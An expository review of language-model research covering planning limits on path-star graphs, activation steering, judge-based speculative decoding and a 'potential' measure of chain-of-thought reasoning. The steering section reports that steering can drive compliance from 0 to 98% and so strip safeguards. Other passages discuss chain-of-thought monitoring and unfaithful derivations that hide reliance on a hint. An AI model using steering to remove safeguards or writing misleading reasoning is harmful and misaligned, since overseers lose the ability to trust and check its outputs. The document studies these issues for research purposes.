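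The training results also fit the search argument. Models trained directly on six-step paths never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter paths beat chance at up to eight steps. Models could therefore carry out the procedure on paths of those lengths but could not discover it by training on them directly. Xu and colleagues note that in earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and others, small models handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard problems, which supports Frydenlund's point about easier versions.

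Evidence from ordinary text shows that language models do some planning. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, internally represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line, and that changing those representations changed the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether models choose "a" or "an" to suit a noun they have not yet written. Small models failed, although they usually produced the expected noun when given the right article.

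The planning found so far is mostly short-range. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), signs of upcoming tokens in the internal states of Llama and Qwen models faded quickly with distance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found the same in models writing out a chain of thought. When the next two tokens were predicted from the internal states, the correct token was among the top five guesses over half the time. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular pattern. These findings rule out the broad reading that next-token training cannot teach planning at all, but they do not contradict the narrower result about path-star graphs.

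The result matters least for models that reason in writing before they answer. A model that first writes the path backwards finds the hard first step through a series of lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan named training on chains of thought as an immediate workaround. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step graphs after 20 training updates.

That training supplied the right reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can let the model find useful reasoning on its own. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that feedback alone could teach a model with no ability to plan to find the correct plan, but they did not test this. Nagarajan and colleagues leave both reinforcement learning and chains of thought out of their argument.

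Xu and colleagues think that models' need to write their reasoning down is useful for safety. If models cannot carry out long plans internally, people who monitor their chains of thought have a better chance of spotting a harmful plan. The evidence for this limit comes from star graphs, and it is still unknown whether the limit applies to other kinds of reasoning.

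## Steering, speeding up and examining language models

Three of Bachmann's papers start from an already trained language model, unlike the next-token paper, which was about training. The earliest of the three is about changing what such a model writes without retraining it.

### Steering by internal activations

Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this that takes little compute, called concept guidance, in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. It starts with example replies labelled for a concept such as humour. A linear classifier learns to detect the concept from the model's activations alone, and its weights form a direction w in activation space. While the model writes, the software replaces an activation vector h with h + αw, rescaled to the original length of h, in the layers where the classifier was most accurate. A positive α should strengthen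 the concept and a negative one weaken it, but too large a value turns the output into gibberish.

Earlier work had mostly steered truthfulness. The researchers added humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness, which they defined as helping with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones, and tested four models of about 7 billion parameters. Truthfulness was fairly easy to steer, while humour, creativity and quality needed careful tuning. Appropriateness was the hardest. A classifier could detect it in Llama-2's chat model with about 90% accuracy, but steering along that direction made models comply more, or refuse more, whatever the request. In the best case, steering moved the compliance rate from 0 to 98%, and the researchers point out that the method could therefore also remove a model's safeguards. Logistic regression was the best detector, but in three of the four models steering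 worked better on average with a simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations for examples with and without the concept.

### Speculative decoding with a judge

*Judge Decoding* also applies a linear classifier to activations, this time to make a large model generate text faster. To produce one token, a large model must read all its parameters from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic, so processing several tokens at once takes hardly any longer than processing one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model therefore drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass.

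Let q be the small model's probability for a drafted token and p the large model's. The large model always accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the small model does, in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities.

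Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The small model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, while the large model gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. The small model proposes A 60% of the time and the large model accepts half of those proposals, so the output is A 30% of the time and B the other 70%. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, and the same holds for any number of possible tokens.

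This rule tests whether the two models agree, so it can reject a good token. When Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o, a strong model from OpenAI, write drafts for Llama-3.1-405B to check, the checker accepted only about two tokens before its first rejection. It also rejected many tokens in Wikipedia summaries written by people. Better drafts did not get higher acceptance, as the 8-billion-parameter model accepted slightly fewer tokens from the 405-billion-parameter model than the larger model accepted from the smaller one.

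The researchers noticed that a large model often reacts to a mistake in its input. When they had Llama-405B continue from the statement that the capital of France is Berlin, it wrote that it was "just kidding" and gave Paris as the answer. This suggested that the activations at a wrong token already contain a sign of the error.

They trained a judge to detect this sign using 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer from various language models. They reviewed every answer by hand and marked where the mistakes were, because language models located them too imprecisely. Tokens counted as good if they were in a correct answer or came before the mistake in a wrong one. Mistaken tokens counted as bad and got more weight in training because good tokens were about 20 times as common. Training the judge, which has only 16,400 parameters, took under 1.5 hours and left the large model unchanged.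 During generation, the system accepts a token if it passes either the judge or the ordinary rule.

The speed-ups below are relative to the large model generating text alone, one request at a time. HuggingFace is a popular but unoptimised software library, and gpt-fast is an optimised one.

| Models and rule | Average acceptance length | Speed-up in HuggingFace | Speed-up in gpt-fast | Tokens per second in gpt-fast |
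|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B drafts for 70B, standard | 6.4 | 1.5× | 1.7× | 76.7 |
| 8B drafts for 70B, judge | 18.8 | 2× | 3× | 141.8 |
| 8B drafts for 405B, standard | 6.3 | 5.3× | 1.78× | 58.7 |
| 8B drafts for 405B, judge | 19.7 | 9.7× | 3.9× | 129.3 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 9 times was measured with HuggingFace's software. In gpt-fast, where the figures are closer to real use, the judge made the 405B model about 2.2 times as fast as ordinary speculative decoding did. For the 70B model, EAGLE-2, which drafts with a small add-on module, was faster than the judge in HuggingFace but slower in gpt-fast.

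Accuracy stayed close to the large model's on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and general knowledge. But when the researchers removed the coding examples from the judge's training data, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 86.6% to 80.4%. The small model alone scored 71.3%, so the system lost about 40% of the large model's advantage over it.

The judge also removes the mathematical guarantee. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that if the small model overrates a token and the judge approves it, the token appears with the small model's probability rather than the large model's. In the example above, A would appear 60% of the time instead of 30%. The judge's training labels cover only correctness, so the output could drift towards the small model's style or its pattern of refusing requests. Benchmarks that measure correctness would probably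 not detect this.

### Successors to the judge

Later methods are mostly designed to avoid hand labelling. *SelfJudge* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the large model to create the labels. The large model writes a response, and the software finds the places where the small model would have chosen a different token. At each one, the software swaps in the small model's token and measures how much this lowers the probability the large model gives to the token there and the 20 that follow. If the probability hardly drops, as when "It's" replaces "It is", the swap is labelled acceptable.

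This extends judging to tasks that have no single right answer, such as summarising. With Llama models of 70 and 8 billion parameters, SelfJudge was about 22% faster than standard speculative decoding on grade-school mathematics, and accuracy rose from 93% to 94%. On general knowledge, it was about 23% faster, but accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.8%. The method still used some outside information, because the researchers set the cut-off for an acceptable swap using 100 mathematics questions with known answers.

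*Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DropMatch, which decides whether to accept a drafted token without a trained judge. DropMatch makes five copies of the large model's final activations and randomly sets some of the numbers in each to zero, a technique called dropout, so the copies give slightly different predictions. It accepts the token if the small model's prediction is no further from the average of these predictions than the most distant of the five is, or if a majority of the five choose that token.

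The reported speedups over standard speculative decoding range from 1.09 to 1.33 times, with almost no speedup on HumanEval. Accuracy also fell somewhat, with the 70B Llama model's HumanEval score dropping from 81.7% to 78.7% when drafts were 10 tokens long. DropMatch's advantage is on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and colleagues found that AutoJudge, an earlier method with automatic labels, lost accuracy rapidly on instruction-following after training on mathematics, while DropMatch stayed stable. *JuDi* (2026) likewise replaces the trained judge with a measure of how far the two models' predictions diverge.

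Accepting more tokens does not always save time. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) tested five relaxed rules that need no training. They raised accepted tokens per round by a factor of 1.34 on average but made the outputs 1.54 times longer. Measuring tokens per second does not capture this extra length. The result may not apply to trained judges, for which the quality of the training data seems to matter most. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification*, an AutoJudge trained mostly on mathematics beat one trained mostly on code, even on a coding test. This complicates the advice in *Judge Decoding* to train on data similar to the task.

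*FlexiDiT*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, pursues the same goal for image and video generation by using less computation for some of the steps that turn noise into a picture.

### The potential of a chain of thought

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann and colleagues asked which parts of a model's written reasoning help it reach the right answer. Their measure, the potential, is the probability that the model gets the right answer if it continues from a given point in its reasoning. For a question x with correct answer y*, and the reasoning c up to point t,

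pot(c up to t; x) = P(final answer = y* | x, c up to t).

Nobody can calculate the potential exactly, so the researchers estimated it by having the model continue from the same point 128 times and counting the correct answers. If 32 of the 128 continuations are correct, the estimated potential is 0.25. If 96 are correct after one more step of reasoning, the estimate rises to 0.75, and that step has got the model past something it often fails at. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 4 percentage points, so chance could not explain such a rise.

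They repeated this at points along each piece of reasoning to get a curve. A curve with 20 points takes well over a thousand times as many tokens as the original response. The paper focuses on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers.

The curves had several recurring features:

- An insight is a sharp rise at a step that a person would also find important. In a problem about fitting boxes inside a sphere, the potential of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, rose when it noticed that two sides of the box could be equal.
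- A tangent is a stretch of reasoning that lowers the potential. In the same problem, the model tried a standard inequality that was valid but too weak to give the answer.
- A jump is a sharp rise at a step that looks trivial. In one response the rise came at the word "corresponding", perhaps because it made the model state actual values instead of calculating further.
- A lucky guess is a correct answer that the reasoning does not support. The potential stays near zero until the very end. Qwen3-0.6B answered one question with 80 and wrote that its reasoning did not establish this.

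A model's difficulties can differ from a person's. One question gives the total time of a 9-kilometre walk and a coffee stop at two walking speeds. A person would find it hardest to set up the equations and solve them for the slower speed, 2.5 kilometres an hour, but completing that step barely raised the model's potential. The potential rose more in the easy steps that followed, working out the length of the coffee stop and adding up the final time.

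### How often the patterns occur

The researchers then counted these features in correct responses to AIME 2024 questions, leaving out questions that a model always solved. They cut each response into 20 chunks. An insight was a rise in potential of at least 40 percentage points from one chunk to the next, except at the end, and a tangent was a fall of at least 30 percentage points over any distance. They took a late spike, where the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point, as a sign of a guess. A steady curve never fell by more than 10 percentage points from one chunk to the next.

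| Model | Reasoning model | Insights | Tangents | Late spikes | Steady curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Bachmann and colleagues took the frequent insights as a sign that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps, as it often does for people. The claim about key steps is well supported, and it also holds for path-star graphs, where all the difficulty is in the first node. The comparison with people is weaker, because the insights column counts every sharp rise before the end, including jumps, which only a human reader can tell apart from insights.

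They also concluded that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, go on more tangents and have more erratic curves, but the table does not separate the two groups. Llama-3.1-70B had more than twice as many tangents as Qwen3-32B, and both Llama models had fewer steady curves. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the two Qwen3 models had the most tangents, at 35% and 40%, but Qwen3-32B also had the most steady curves. Differences between model families may explain as much as reasoning training does.

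The paper attributes the tangents of reasoning models partly to overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Later evidence suggests this is uncommon. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Further reasoning lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the answer. Most tangents are therefore probably mistakes made before the model has found the answer.

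Sampling noise makes the curves look more erratic than they are. If the true potential stayed at 0.5, chance alone would more often than not produce at least one fall of over 10 points in 20 estimates. Noise is smaller when the potential is near 0 or 1, and it could rarely produce the much larger changes that count as insights or tangents.

### Why a correct response can lose potential

Bachmann and colleagues proved that, among responses that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. The erratic curves are consistent with this result because the proof is about an average, although the researchers presented them as going against it.

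Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Of the responses that end correctly, 80% took the good step and 20% took the bad one. Their average potential after the step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is higher than before, even though the potential of those that took the bad step fell to 0.2 and recovered only later.

The proof is also weak support for the paper's idea that each token adds evidence for the answer. The average rises because the researchers kept only the responses that succeeded. The estimated chances of football teams that went on to win would rise on average for the same reason, so the result reveals little about reasoning itself.

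Bachmann and colleagues showed that steadier reasoning is possible. They sampled several possible next chunks of a response, kept the one with the highest potential and repeated this until the model answered. The resulting responses were more concise, and their potential rose steadily. The procedure needs the correct answer in advance, so it can't help a model with a new problem, and with enough samples it could select a lucky guess.

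### Guesses and borrowed reasoning

Lucky guesses can raise a model's score on a common measure called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. Researchers use it to test whether a model can solve a problem, even unreliably. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing an answer, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of getting credit. When Bachmann and colleagues discounted responses with late spikes, the pass@k scores of the two Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025 were much lower.

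A hard final calculation would also produce a late spike, so a spike doesn't prove that the model guessed. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) supports the general concern that correct answers can come with invalid reasoning, using problems whose steps a program can check. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of correct answers at a reasoning depth of 15, but 31.6% at a depth of 23. The problem probably depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Qwen3-32B had no late spikes on AIME 2024, and no model had more than 2% on MATH-500.

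The last experiment tested whether one model's reasoning can help another. The researchers gave the small Qwen3-0.6B the first part of a response from Qwen3-32B or from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, and let it finish. As little as 20% of the stronger model's reasoning raised the smaller model's accuracy and let it solve questions it had previously failed. Qwen3-32B's text helped more, but GPT-OSS-20B's also helped, so the benefit does not depend on the two models sharing a style.

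A second test, with Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, is weaker evidence because the borrowed text came from a summary that Qwen3-235B wrote after it finished reasoning. The first fifth of such a summary is the opening of a worked solution, with the false starts removed. The test shows that a weaker model can follow a good solution, which is less surprising than using another model's unfinished reasoning. In both tests, some of the borrowed text may already have contained the answer, and removing those cases would make the result clearer.

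### What the potential shows about a model's reasoning

If the potential rises after a sentence, having that sentence in the text makes a correct answer more likely. This is stronger evidence that the sentence matters than a reader's impression, but it does not show why the sentence helps. The cause could be the sentence's meaning, or a word choice that steers the model away from a mistake it tends to make.

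A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the potential can stay the same while the model writes out a step it needs but always gets right, such as a long multiplication. The potential also can't show whether a model is honest about its reasons. Other researchers test this by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions using it. A model that took its answer from the hint and then wrote a convincing derivation could still have a rising curve.

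Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied the same quantity, which is called the value in reinforcement learning. They mostly measured the chance of reaching the model's original answer, right or wrong, and used a statistical method that finds lasting changes in a noisy curve. They too found that few steps matter much. In one response, a sentence in which the model decided to check for an error had no effect, but a very similar one later raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign.

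They then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. A model trained for the task came close to that score on responses with wrong answers, but did poorly on those with correct ones. This supports the finding that jumps are hard to interpret, and it is a problem for developers who train models to grade reasoning steps by reading them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the potential as a reward for individual steps, which would not rely on how the text looks.

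Du and colleagues also found that larger models and reasoning models improved mainly because more of their responses had a high chance of success from the first step. For one small model, that share rose from 24% to 61% with reasoning switched on. A high chance of success at the start means that the model reliably succeeds when it writes out its reasoning, and it may still need every line of that reasoning. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins.

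A related measure, which Bachmann and colleagues call stability, can be used without knowing the correct answer. It is the share of continuations that reach the same answer as the original response. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a similar idea to choose among a model's answers, because correct answers tend to recur more often than wrong ones when the model rewrites part of its reasoning. The method can only work on average, since Bachmann and colleagues found that models sometimes settle on a wrong answer early and keep returning to it.
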